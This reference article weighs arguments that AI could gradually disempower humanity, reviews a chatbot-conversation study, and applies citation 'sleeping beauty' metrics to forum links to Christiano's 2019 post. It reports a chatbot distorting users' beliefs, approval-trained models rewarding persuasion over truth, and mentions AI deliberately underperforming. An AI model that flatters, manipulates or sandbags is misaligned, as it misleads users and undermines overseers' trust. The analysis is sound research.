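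Another respondent questioned who would be asking for the advice. Organisations develop and deploy most AI, and an organisation can have interests that nobody in it fully shares. A prime minister or chief executive often serves the institution as much as they direct it. The respondent imagined asking an official AI for help and hearing that the country needs a massive reform of its government. The AI can't help with that, because it would be against the law and government overseers are watching, so it offers mental health advice instead. This is a good answer to the idea that advice alone would be enough, but it works less well against Greenblatt's point about selfishness, because the people at the top of the institution would have their own reasons to ask and would be far freer to act on the answer.

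A third reply argued that AI could soon simulate a whole meeting in seconds, so an organisation that waited hours or weeks for people to decide would lose. Suppose team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and team B does the same but requires that its people stay in charge. The author predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and answered with some rough numbers. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. B spends one extra month on alignment, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. If the winner takes everything, B has to start more than a month ahead and also succeed, so its chance is

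2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

It would have been 1/2 if alignment had put B at no disadvantage. The loss is severe, but B suffers it only once. Greenblatt thought the real disagreement was over whether the losses would continue forever, as his opponent expected. If keeping people in charge reduced B's power relative to A's by 1 per cent every month, B would have about 30 per cent of its relative power left after ten years, and it would keep falling. Neither side offered evidence on whether to expect a one-time loss or a continuing one. Greenblatt's assumption of a one-time loss seems reasonable for a company whose AI can act freely on its owners' behalf, but less so for one whose people insist on approving important decisions.

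In a later discussion, an author said the crucial question was whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and admitted being uncertain. The author compared humanity to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives, but other people in the city care only about growth. The representatives see what is happening, but looking after the monkeys leaves them making less money than their rivals, and they gradually lose influence. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The comparison shows how a loyal adviser could fail, but it assumes that the loyal side is a permanent minority.

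A bad outcome also may not prove that an AI was misaligned. A commenter pointed out that people often want incompatible things. Somebody may want to be safe in twenty years and also want, right now, not to question their beliefs or cause trouble. An AI that respects the second wish could lead to disaster while following its user's preferences. One author recalled disagreeing with Christiano about a similar problem years earlier. An adviser that pushed its user towards wiser choices might avoid the disaster, but it would have to decide which of the user's wishes counted.

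Greenblatt thought that if people solved alignment, some of them could keep control and cheaply provide for the rest. He didn't expect the typical person to find this reassuring, and he worried about small groups using AI to seize power. His objection counts strongly against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control to institutions nobody directs, but it gives much less reason to think ordinary people would keep the influence they have now.

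*Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper "one of the smarter arguments" but was "very far from convinced". It predicted many competing AI systems, widespread human ownership, and no worldwide collusion of AI against people. The paper's argument doesn't depend on collusion, since separate firms can each replace their workers without agreeing to do so. Widespread ownership is a more relevant objection, because people who own productive AI still have income after they lose their jobs. The paper considers this but argues that owners may keep their wealth while losing their share of economic decisions.

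### The same dispute a year earlier

People had already argued about what alignment would solve. In the title of a post from 2 February 2024, linked under *What failure looks like*, its author claimed that Christiano's scenario isn't an existential risk "and alignment is not the solution". In the discussion below the post, its author was fairly optimistic that society could ban harmful uses of AI, especially if people understood this danger. A commenter was less hopeful, arguing that society had reacted without much effect to social media algorithms that polarise people and to automated spam that makes search engines worse, and that even deepfakes looked hard to ban.

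The 2024 post attracted little interest, with 13 points in the list of links, but its title usefully separates two claims. In the 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues agree with the post's author that alignment isn't enough, and with Christiano that the danger is existential. Greenblatt takes nearly the opposite view, that aligned AI would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues also directly challenge the 2024 author's confidence in bans. They argue that the more money a restriction costs, the more tempting it is to evade, and that it works badly unless most countries adopt it. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps.

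### Would societies put up so little resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh for a kind of *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In his reading, feedback in both papers only makes things worse. Jobs disappear, trust falls and institutions weaken, but nobody organises effectively against this. He considers this unlikely, because people usually respond to new technology with conflict as well as acceptance.

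He also argues that people act on their interpretation of events. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. People might likewise react to the expected arrival of powerful AI long before it arrived. He calls a sudden break in society caused by this expectation a *social singularity*. Depending on the response, AI adoption might slow in some countries, reverse in others, or lead to serious conflict. He doesn't predict which of these will happen, and he treats his historical comparisons as guides to what is possible.

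The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and they propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. They also answer the charge of determinism by citing an article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition can limit what societies do on a large scale even if everyone is free to choose differently for a while. Jedlička cites the same article to explain what determinism is.

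Even so, he identifies a real gap. People would have the most power to resist early on, while companies and governments still needed them. A dock strike works as long as the port needs dockworkers to unload ships. The 2025 paper explains well why the same strike would fail once the cranes were automated, but says little about what dockworkers would do in the years before that. Whether people act in time depends on unions, elections and public opinion, and the paper doesn't explain when these succeed. Part I has a similar weakness, since it dismisses populist movements in a sentence.

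### What chatbot conversations can show

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study looked for *situational disempowerment*, which it defines as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't truly one's own, or acting against one's values.

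A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A small model first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. The ratings covered whether the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, and whether the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings came within one step of human ratings. This is a fairly generous test, because a "moderate" rating counts as close enough when a person chose "severe".

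Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

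The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user adopted a distorted belief and apparently acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, a user expressed regret for an action they had taken with the chatbot's help. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because many people would never return to the chatbot to say they regretted following its advice.

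In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why. The people who leave feedback may have changed, for example, or users may have come to trust AI more.

The study gives good evidence that some people let a chatbot replace their own judgement and that this sometimes hurts them, but very little about whether humanity will lose control of its institutions. Its definition of situational disempowerment excludes someone who loses their job to AI but understands exactly what has happened, and a citizen whose vote no longer affects anything. A low rate in software development also isn't evidence about whether AI will replace programmers, which matters much more to the 2025 argument.

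Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection between the two. Before people compete with independent AI, they will probably compete with other people who use it. If these human-AI teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values as the teams take it over. This is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues didn't observe teams, competition or institutional change. A direct test would need measurements like those Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes, and how well democratic processes still influence what governments do.

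One result fits the 2019 post better than the 2025 paper. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that predicts human preferences, of the kind companies use in training, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A thumbs-up is easy to measure, but it can reward persuading people over helping them find out what's true. The result doesn't prove that training on approval caused the behaviour, and they note that some people may simply want to defer to an AI. But it is a small, real example of the gap between proxy and goal that Part I predicted would grow.

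### Does praise for the 2025 thesis count for the 2019 post?

The answer depends on what someone admires in the 2025 paper. It describes a catastrophe that happens without a sudden attack, is hidden behind years of prosperity, and is too complicated for people to oversee, but Part I had already described this in 2019. Christiano deserves credit for that, although he said at the time that his concerns weren't new.

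Critch and Clarke have a much better claim than Christiano to credit for the idea that aligning each AI system wouldn't be enough. Christiano's stories assume that people have failed to solve intent alignment, and in 2021 he argued against Critch's view that the danger would largely remain even if they succeeded. Evidence for this part of the 2025 thesis would count against Christiano's position in that debate.

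The explanation of why institutions serve people owes most to economists and political scientists, including those who studied rentier states decades before either text. The 2025 thesis does not support Part II of the 2019 post, because Part II is about influence-seeking systems, which Kulveit and colleagues say their argument does not need. Praise for *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore supports the 2019 post's picture of how losing control might look to people living through it, but supports its account of the cause only where the AI is pursuing a bad proxy.

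## What is a sleeping beauty in science, and how is one measured?

Anthony van Raan, who studies citation statistics at Leiden University, often met scientists who said their papers would be ignored for a while because they were ahead of their time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose discoveries about heredity in plants took 34 years to catch on. Admirers of *What failure looks like* make a similar claim about Christiano. Such claims can be checked for journal papers because databases record how many citations a paper receives each year. Van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) introduced the term *sleeping beauty* for a paper with a late burst of citations. The *prince* is the later paper that starts the burst.

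### Garfield's search for late successes

According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), sociologists had described scientists resisting new ideas before the term "sleeping beauty" existed, and in 1972 Stent argued that a discovery is premature when nobody can connect it logically to accepted knowledge. Eugene Garfield could go further because he owned the Science Citation Index, then the only database of its kind. He first used the phrase "delayed recognition" in 1980.

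A decade later, Garfield (1990) set a numerical test in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*. A paper had to receive no more than 10 citations a year at age 10, and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 of the 750 most cited papers in his database passed. His search could find only papers that had become famous, because each of those 750 had more than 1,300 citations.

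Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003), in *Better Late Than Never?*, started instead with all the papers in the 1980 volume of the index, about 450,000 of them, and followed them until 2000. They looked for papers cited at most once in their first three years that later received at least 50 citations, and at least ten times the average for their journal. They found 60. When they required at most two citations in the first five years, 16 were left.

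Garfield himself became sceptical of delayed recognition. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) reports that the 60 papers amounted to 1.3 in every 10,000, and concludes that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

### Van Raan's thresholds

Van Raan's paper appeared the same year and made the subject popular. He measured three things, leaving out authors' citations of their own work:

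- *Depth of sleep* is the average number of citations a year during the quiet period. Up to 1 is deep sleep, and between 1 and 2 is less deep.
- *Length of sleep* is the duration of that period. He tested every length from five to ten years.
- *Awakening intensity* is the number of citations in the next four years. The lowest class he counted was 21 to 30.

Of about a million papers published in 1988, 41 slept deeply for ten years and then received 21 to 30 citations in four years. Only seven deep sleepers received more. Van Raan fitted a formula to all his counts. In this formula, the number of sleeping beauties falls with the 2.7th power of the length of sleep and the 6.6th power of the awakening intensity. Doubling the length of sleep therefore makes sleeping beauties about 6.5 times rarer, and doubling the intensity makes them almost 100 times rarer.

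He excluded papers that attract a substantial number of citations soon after publication and many more over the following years, which he called "Classics". A sleeping beauty must have few early citations as well as a large late rise.

The most extreme case van Raan found was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans. It presented a model of supergravity, a type of theory that extends Einstein's account of gravity and is closely related to string theory. For ten years nobody else cited it, and in the next four it received 64 citations. The "prince", the paper that brought it to attention, was a 1995 paper by Joseph Polchinski. Van Raan asked both men what had happened. When Romans published, there was little activity in supergravity. By 1995 string theorists were more ready for the idea, and Polchinski found the same phenomenon without knowing about Romans's paper. A colleague then remembered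 it, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara. Polchinski cited it, and other physicists then did too.

The awakening depended both on a change in the field and on the colleague remembering Romans's paper. Without the colleague, string theorists could have taken up the idea just as quickly while the paper stayed asleep.

Van Raan's choice of example also affected later citations of the supergravity paper. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) found that since 2004, papers about sleeping beauties in management science, biological engineering and marketing have cited it. They cite it because it is famous for having been neglected, not for its work on supergravity.

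### Where should the cut-offs go?

Van Raan's rule puts a paper in deep sleep if it has at most 10 citations in its first ten years, but that cutoff is arbitrary. The physicist Sidney Redner, who looked for "revived classics" in the *Physical Review* journals, called his own limits arbitrary too. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* required a paper to have more than 300 citations, with an average citation age above 0.75 of the paper's own age. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* (2005) used limits of 250 and 0.7.

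Small choices like these can decide individual cases, including Garfield's. Mir and Ausloos found that other people had cited his 1980 essay, which introduced "delayed recognition", only 10 times by the end of 2004. It then received 20 citations from 2007 to 2010. Mir and Ausloos call it a clear sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, with van Raan's own paper as its prince. But van Raan's lowest awakening class starts at 21 citations, one more than the essay received in that period.

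### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a number that can be calculated for any cited paper. They plot the paper's yearly citations and draw a straight line from the publication year to the year with the most citations. A sleeping beauty's citations stay far below this line for a long time, then rise sharply to meet it.

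Let *t* be the paper's age in years and *c*ₜ the number of citations it receives at that age. Let *t*ₘ be its age in its best year and *P* the number of citations in that year. The height of the line at age *t* is

*ℓ*ₜ = *c*₀ + (*P* − *c*₀) × *t*/*t*ₘ,

and the beauty coefficient *B* is

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), added up from *t* = 0 to *t* = *t*ₘ.

The term max(1, *c*ₜ) is the larger of 1 and that year's citation count. It avoids division by zero in years without citations. It also makes a gap count for less in years when people were citing the paper, so a paper scores higher when its citations come late.

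Suppose an invented paper receives 0, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 20 citations at ages 0 to 5. The straight line from the first count to the last rises by 4 a year.

| Age | Citations | Height of line | Gap | Gap divided by max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to *B* = 19. If citations had grown steadily along the line, *B* would have been 0. If a paper's citations rise quickly and then level off before its best year, they lie above the line and *B* is negative. A paper whose best year is the year of publication has a *B* of 0 by definition.

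Ke and colleagues define the *awakening year* as the year in which the paper's point on the graph is farthest from the line. Because the line is straight, this is also the year with the largest gap. In this example, it is age 4, just before the jump.

### Results from 22 million papers

The group computed *B* for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society and 22,379,244 in Web of Science, a database covering most fields of research, all with at least one citation. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption, the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces. The paper awoke in 2002, which Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) attributes to new methods of purifying water.

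Most papers had low scores, but the scores ran continuously from low to extremely high, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. It is therefore hard to say how common sleeping beauties are, because any percentage depends on the cut-off chosen. Works in Progress interprets the 2015 results as raising van Raan's estimate of about 0.01 per cent at least 100-fold, but that increase also depends on a cut-off. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the coefficient needs no parameters, but users still have to pick a threshold for selecting papers. The improvement is that they can see the full range of scores before choosing one.

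Chance alone does not explain the long sleeps. Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among the physics papers, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest *B* in the shuffled data was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data.

They also found that the strongest cases often woke when researchers in another discipline discovered them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80 per cent drew at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own subject. One was a 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary, which described the social network of a small group that split up. Almost nobody noticed it for some 30 years. Its princes were Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, who in 2002 used Zachary's network to test a method for finding communities within networks. The network then became a standard test case. Researchers who now cite the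 paper mostly use its network, and they needn't agree with Zachary about why groups split.

### Why papers go unnoticed

Recognition is often delayed because a necessary technique does not yet exist. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes several sleeping beauties in physics that analysed systems experimenters could imagine but not yet build. In 1947 Philip Wallace calculated how electrons behave in a single layer of graphite, now called graphene. Citations to his work rose sharply after Andrei Geim and Konstantin Novoselov learned to make such layers more than half a century later.

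In other cases, scientists know about a method but have little reason to use it. At meetings in the United States and Europe, Thomas Anderson showed pictures made with his 1951 technique for preserving the shape of specimens under an electron microscope. The technique became popular only when scanning electron microscopes became practical in the late 1960s.

A finding can also be overlooked because no theory yet explains why it matters. Lowell Hokin gave an example in the Institute for Scientific Information's *More Delayed Recognition. Part 1. Examples from the Genetics of Color Blindness* (1989). A paper he co-wrote in 1953 about a chemical change in cell membranes appeared in a leading biochemistry journal but got little attention. In a 1975 paper, Bob Michell proposed that the change was connected with the release of calcium inside cells, and about five years later citations to both papers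 rose steeply.

Sometimes the paper reaches the wrong readers, as Zachary's did. J. G. Oldroyd's work on how polymers flow was highly mathematical, while the people who processed polymers in the 1950s worked mainly by experiment. Different audiences can also notice the same paper at very different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) computed two beauty coefficients for each of 852,919 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. The correlation between them was 0.09, so knowing that scientists were slow to cite a paper barely helps predict whether inventors were slow too.

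Scientists whose work was neglected may prefer the explanation that it contradicted accepted views. In 1948, Raymond Ahlquist proposed that adrenaline acts on two kinds of receptor, which didn't fit what people had believed since 1890. One journal rejected the paper, and he said that another published it because he was friends with a well-known physiologist. The paper averaged 8 citations a year in its first decade and reached 134 in 1967. Ahlquist recalled that people had ignored it for five years, but Garfield thought the citation counts showed at least ten.

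Much of the evidence about causes comes from successful scientists explaining their own early obscurity, and Ahlquist's slip is a reason to treat such accounts with caution. The causes also overlap. Hokin mentioned both theory and technology, and Ahlquist's paper may have benefited from a general return of interest in receptors. Timing is better evidence. If citations jump soon after a new instrument becomes available, as with Wallace and Anderson, the instrument is a more likely cause than a change in scientists' opinions.

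### What the coefficient misses

*B* depends on the highest peak so far, so both the score and the awakening year can change as a paper ages. Suppose the invented paper above receives 20 citations a year from age 5 to age 9 and then 50 at age 10. The line now runs to the new peak, so *B* rises from 19 to about 28. The awakening year moves from age 4 to age 9, even though people had already been citing the paper regularly for years. Such changes matter much more for recent papers whose citations are still rising than for old papers. Ke and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the physics papers with a positive score had already dropped below half their peak in yearly citations.

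The formula also doesn't specify which year to use when a paper's citations peak in more than one. Garfield's 1980 essay peaked at 19 citations in both 2018 and 2023, so Mir and Ausloos had to report two coefficients, 159.55 and 144.62.

Growth in publishing can look like delayed recognition. If a field publishes 100 papers in one year and doubles its output every year after that, and 1 per cent of each year's papers cite the same article, the article receives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 citations. This gives *B* ≈ 3, although the share of papers citing the article never changed. Van Raan adjusted his counts because his database grew from 656,991 papers in 1980 to 1,046,839 in 2000. The coefficient includes no such adjustment, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages or disciplines may be problematic. Growth would cause the same problem in measuring recognition on a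 fast-growing online forum.

A paper's score and awakening year also depend on the database. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete scores 1,419 in the physics journals and awakens in 1987. In Web of Science it scores 2,258 and awakens in 1994.

That paper also shows that citations may be a poor measure of attention. Einstein and Niels Bohr argued about it for the rest of their lives, and it even made a headline in the New York Times, but for decades no experiment could test it. The citation record of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper is even more misleading. The paper has a coefficient of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002, but it describes principal component analysis, a method for summarising large data sets that researchers had already used routinely for decades without citing Pearson. Ronald Fisher's 1922 paper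 on his exact test, another standard tool of statistics, has a similar record. In the terms used for Christiano's post, people had put the ideas to use long before they cited the papers.

Researchers still rely on the coefficient despite these problems. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses it to measure whether scientists are slow to recognise papers that open new territory. Malgard, Fazeli-Varzaneh and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative from Costas and colleagues, which uses the year in which a paper reaches half of its total citations. This measure depends less on a single peak, but the halfway year also changes as the paper gains citations.

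Looking only at the successes leads to a different kind of error. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, noted that people describe premature discoveries as "ahead of their time" only in retrospect. Most neglected papers stay neglected, but the famous cases make neglect look like a common early stage of success. In Glänzel and colleagues' data, nobody had cited 21.5 per cent of the 1980 papers by the end of 2000. That is about 97,000 papers, or some 1,600 for each of the 60 that succeeded late. Of the papers that nobody cited in their first five years, only 0.3 per cent collected more than 15 citations in the period, compared with 25 per cent of all papers. Filippo Radicchi, one of the inventors of the coefficient, told Cressey (2015), in *'Sleeping beauty' papers slumber for decades*, that he would expect a ten-year-old paper with no citations to stay uncited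 forever. The reason, Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, is that most unnoticed articles "are not interesting".

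## Do the early gradual-failure posts fit the sleeping-beauty pattern?

Christiano's 2019 post doesn't fit the sleeping-beauty pattern because it never had a long quiet period. Other posts and comments linked to it 35 times in 2019, although it only appeared in mid-March, and 50 times in 2020. Links peaked in 2022, more than two years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper.

### Links to the 2019 post, year by year

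The list of inbound links under *What failure looks like* dates each link. A copy from 27 June 2026 has 298 entries, mostly from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The yearly totals below are this reference's own count. The last column counts a post only once if its author published it under the same title on two forums.

| Year | All links | Without cross-posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from 17 March) | 35 | 32 |
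| 2020 | 50 | 47 |
| 2021 | 33 | 29 |
| 2022 | 63 | 54 |
| 2023 | 45 | 39 |
| 2024 | 26 | 25 |
| 2025 | 31 | 26 |
| 2026 (to 27 June) | 15 | 13 |

The full year with the fewest links to the post was 2024, when it was five years old, so it looks more like a post that was slowly losing attention than one whose recognition was delayed. It received slightly more links in 2025, but still fewer than in any year from 2020 to 2023 or in the nine and a half months after it appeared.

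The beauty coefficient compares these totals with a straight line from the first year's total to the peak. Here the line rises from 35 to 63 in three years, about 9.3 a year.

| Year | Links | Height of line | Gap | Gap divided by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 50 | 44.3 | −5.7 | −0.11 |
| 2021 | 33 | 53.7 | 20.7 | 0.63 |
| 2022 | 63 | 63 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient is the sum of the last column, about 0.5. Formally, the post "awoke" in 2021, but only because one weaker year fell between two stronger ones.

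The strongest scientific cases have coefficients in the thousands, but they had decades to reach them, far longer than a seven-year-old post has had. A fairer comparison is a hypothetical post that received one link a year from 2019 to 2024 and then 63 in 2025, the same peak as Christiano's post. Its coefficient would be 155.

A late burst of links could no longer make the 2019 post a sleeping beauty on this measure. Even if the post received 100 links in 2026, far more than in any earlier year, the coefficient would rise only to about 5. The line would then run from 35 links in 2019 to 100 in 2026, but each year's gap is divided by the links the post received that year. A record in 2026 is also unlikely. At the rate up to 27 June, the post would end the year with about 31 links. At the faster rate up to 30 April, the date of the latest link in the copy, it would end with about 46.

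### Is 35 links a lot?

Adding a link to a forum comment takes a few seconds, much less effort than citing a paper in a journal, so van Raan's cut-off for deep sleep, an average of one citation a year, would be far too low for a popular forum. The 2019 post could in principle have collected dozens of links and still been obscure by LessWrong's standards.

Comparison with other posts is a better measure. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, published in December 2023, ranks LessWrong's 2022 posts by the combined karma of the posts and comments that linked to them. The top post, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, had 158 links, and the second had 73. Christiano's post drew 108 in 2022 and 2023 together, when it was three to four years old. This comparison may overstate its recognition, since its list includes links from the EA Forum and the ranking may not. Still, an obscure post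 would not have drawn nearly as many links.

Forum growth could also have distorted the pattern. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that LessWrong published 1,703 posts in 2018, 4,506 in 2021 and 5,330 in 2022. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports 6,264 for 2023, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports 4,826 for 2024. The 2019 post therefore received about 7 links per thousand LessWrong posts in 2021, 12 in 2022, 7 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. These rates are rough because many of the links come from comments or the EA Forum.

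Adjusting for LessWrong's growth makes the early attention look stronger. The 35 links to Christiano's post in 2019 would come to almost 8 per thousand posts, about the same rate as in 2021 or 2023, even if the forum had published as many posts in 2019 as it did in 2021. It probably published fewer, so the true rate was probably higher. Growth also explains little of the 2022 peak, since the number of posts rose by 18 per cent from 2021 to 2022 while links to the post nearly doubled.

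### What is in the list

Many of the links show only that somebody thought others should read the post. At least fifteen of the 63 entries for 2022 come from introductions, courses, or question threads for newcomers. One is a collection of links that someone had emailed to a machine-learning researcher who was curious about alignment, and another announces a local meetup. The list also includes Italian translations of introductory material, the results of the *2019 Review*, and a 2024 appeal for donations to LessWrong. Teaching therefore accounts for a good deal of the 2022 peak. These links are evidence of attention, but only weak evidence that anyone was developing the ideas.

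Some of the links come from critical posts, including Grue_Slinky's in 2019 and one from 2024 arguing that the scenario wasn't an existential risk. Others may come from Christiano himself. Self-links can matter a lot on LessWrong, where one commenter on the pingback ranking expected all of their own posts to drop out if self-links were excluded. But the early links to the 2019 post include a newsletter, a grant report, two charity comparisons and several replies by other people, so removing Christiano's own links wouldn't leave a period without any.

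Cross-posts inflate the totals in a few places. A November 2025 essay on AI self-replication appears three times, once from LessWrong and twice from the EA Forum. Without cross-posts, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.4, and the rise between 2024 and 2025 shrinks to a single link, from 25 to 26.

The partial first year has the opposite effect. At its 2019 rate, the post would have drawn about 44 links in a full twelve months. Starting the line at 44 gives a coefficient of about 0.7. Counting only posts, not comments, gives about 0.6. These choices make little difference compared with the invented sleeper's score of 155.

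The best evidence of a revival comes from counting only posts and ignoring comments. Eleven posts linked to Christiano's in 2024 and about 21 did in 2025, or 10 and about 16 with cross-posts removed. The total including comments hardly changed, because fewer comments mentioned it.

It is much less clear that the 2025 paper caused this. Four of the year's 31 links, including one from a post called *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, date from the first twelve days of January, before the paper came out. Only three of the 31 come from pages with "gradual disempowerment" in the title, and one of those is a comment under the paper's announcement. The others include a funder's list of technical research it wanted to support and an analysis of AI systems that deliberately underperform. If the paper were the "prince" that woke Christiano's post, more of the new links would probably come from discussions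 of the paper's subject.

### Could Part I have slept while Part II was awake?

The yearly totals count links to the post as a whole. People could have neglected Part I for years and linked to the post for Part II, then linked mainly for Part I after January 2025, with little change in the totals.

A sample of seven early posts that link to Christiano's stories gives little support to the sleeping-beauty pattern. The sample is not random, since all seven posts discuss the stories at some length.

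| Date | Linking post | Part it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Grue_Slinky's critique | Part I |
| July 2020 | Pace's summary | Both |
| September 2020 | Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* | Part I |
| January 2021 | Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* | Part I |
| June 2021 | The survey by Clarke and colleagues | Both |
| November 2022 | DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* | Part II |
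| November 2022 | DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* | Part II |

Five of the seven posts in the sample discuss Part I, and three of those concentrate on it. People who disliked or doubted Part I also wrote about it, which is evidence against neglect. The only two posts that mainly use Part II are by the same team.

Comments written for the *2019 Review* were similarly mixed. Shah singled out Part II of *What failure looks like*, while Zack_M_Davis commented on both parts. niplav had cited the post many times, mostly to explain how apps that compete for attention resemble what Part I describes. If this habit was at all common, a fair number of the early links were about Part I.

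There is no comparable sample for 2025 and 2026, and titles from those years are a poor guide to which part an author had in mind. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* sounds closer to Part I, but at least one commenter discussing the 2025 paper brought up the 2019 post because of Part II. A shift towards Part I after January 2025 is quite possible.

However, even an extreme shift would not make Part I a sleeping beauty. Suppose that only a fifth of the links were about Part I in every year up to 2024, and that all 31 were about it in 2025. Its totals for 2019 to 2025 would be roughly 7, 10, 7, 13, 9, 5 and 31. Despite the jump in the last year, its coefficient would be about 8, compared with 75 for an idea that had one link a year before the same peak of 31. Judging by the sample, a fifth is probably too low for the early years.

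### Critch's post had no late awakening either

The list under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is shorter, with 137 entries in a copy from August 2026. One entry is from a 2020 post whose author presumably added the link later.

| Year | Links to Critch's post |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 (from 31 March) | 26 |
| 2022 | 39 |
| 2023 | 38 |
| 2024 | 16 |
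| 2025 | 13 |
| 2026 (to August) | 4 |

Counted from 2021, the coefficient is 0. Links peaked in the first full year, so there were no years between the start and the peak when they could have fallen below the line.

If new interest in an idea sends readers back to its early sources, Critch's post should have gained more from the 2025 thesis than Christiano's, because its argument is closer to that thesis. Instead, links to it fell from 16 in 2024 to 13 in 2025. Several of the 13 are cross-posts, leaving nine different titles, none of which mentions gradual disempowerment. They include an introduction to multi-agent safety and an essay comparing cancer with other kinds of optimisation that go wrong.

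This result is better evidence about the post than about the idea. Kulveit and colleagues cited *TASRA* for the production web, not the 2021 post, so anyone who followed their references would have found the idea without seeing the post. Critch's production web could therefore have become more influential in 2025 while links to his post declined.

### What link counts leave out

Academic citations could change the verdict, at least for academics, because the lists cover only a few forums with overlapping readers. If academics had cited Christiano's post once a year until 2024 and then 50 times in 2025, its coefficient among them would be about 120, compared with 0.5 on the forums. To find out, somebody would need to count the post's citations in papers year by year, partly by hand because citation databases cover forum posts badly.

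The links are a poor measure of endorsement. Endorsement would fit the sleeping-beauty pattern only if readers had been indifferent at first, and the *2019 Review* and the 2020 survey show that they weren't.

It is harder to say whether they came to value the post more after 2025, since LessWrong never held a second vote on it. The post has few later comments. In 2023 Erich Grunewald called it "Terrific" and added that it still was after four years. That year Charbel-Raphaël asked Christiano whether he still thought the problems it described were the most important ones if people failed to solve intent alignment, and got no reply. These comments are too few to show a trend in either direction.

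The case for delayed recognition is stronger if recognition is measured by use. The 2020 survey is one clear early use of the post, since it turned both stories into scenarios that researchers could assign probabilities to, but most of the other early links come from discussion, teaching and reading lists.

A delay in use would fit the early lack of research on Part I, but the rise in links in 2025 doesn't show that such research had begun. Some of the 16 or so linking posts may build on Christiano's account of proxies, and others may mention it in passing. The links are compatible with a late start, but they can't show that researchers started from Christiano's post.

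## Why did gradual-failure stories gain weight after 2025?

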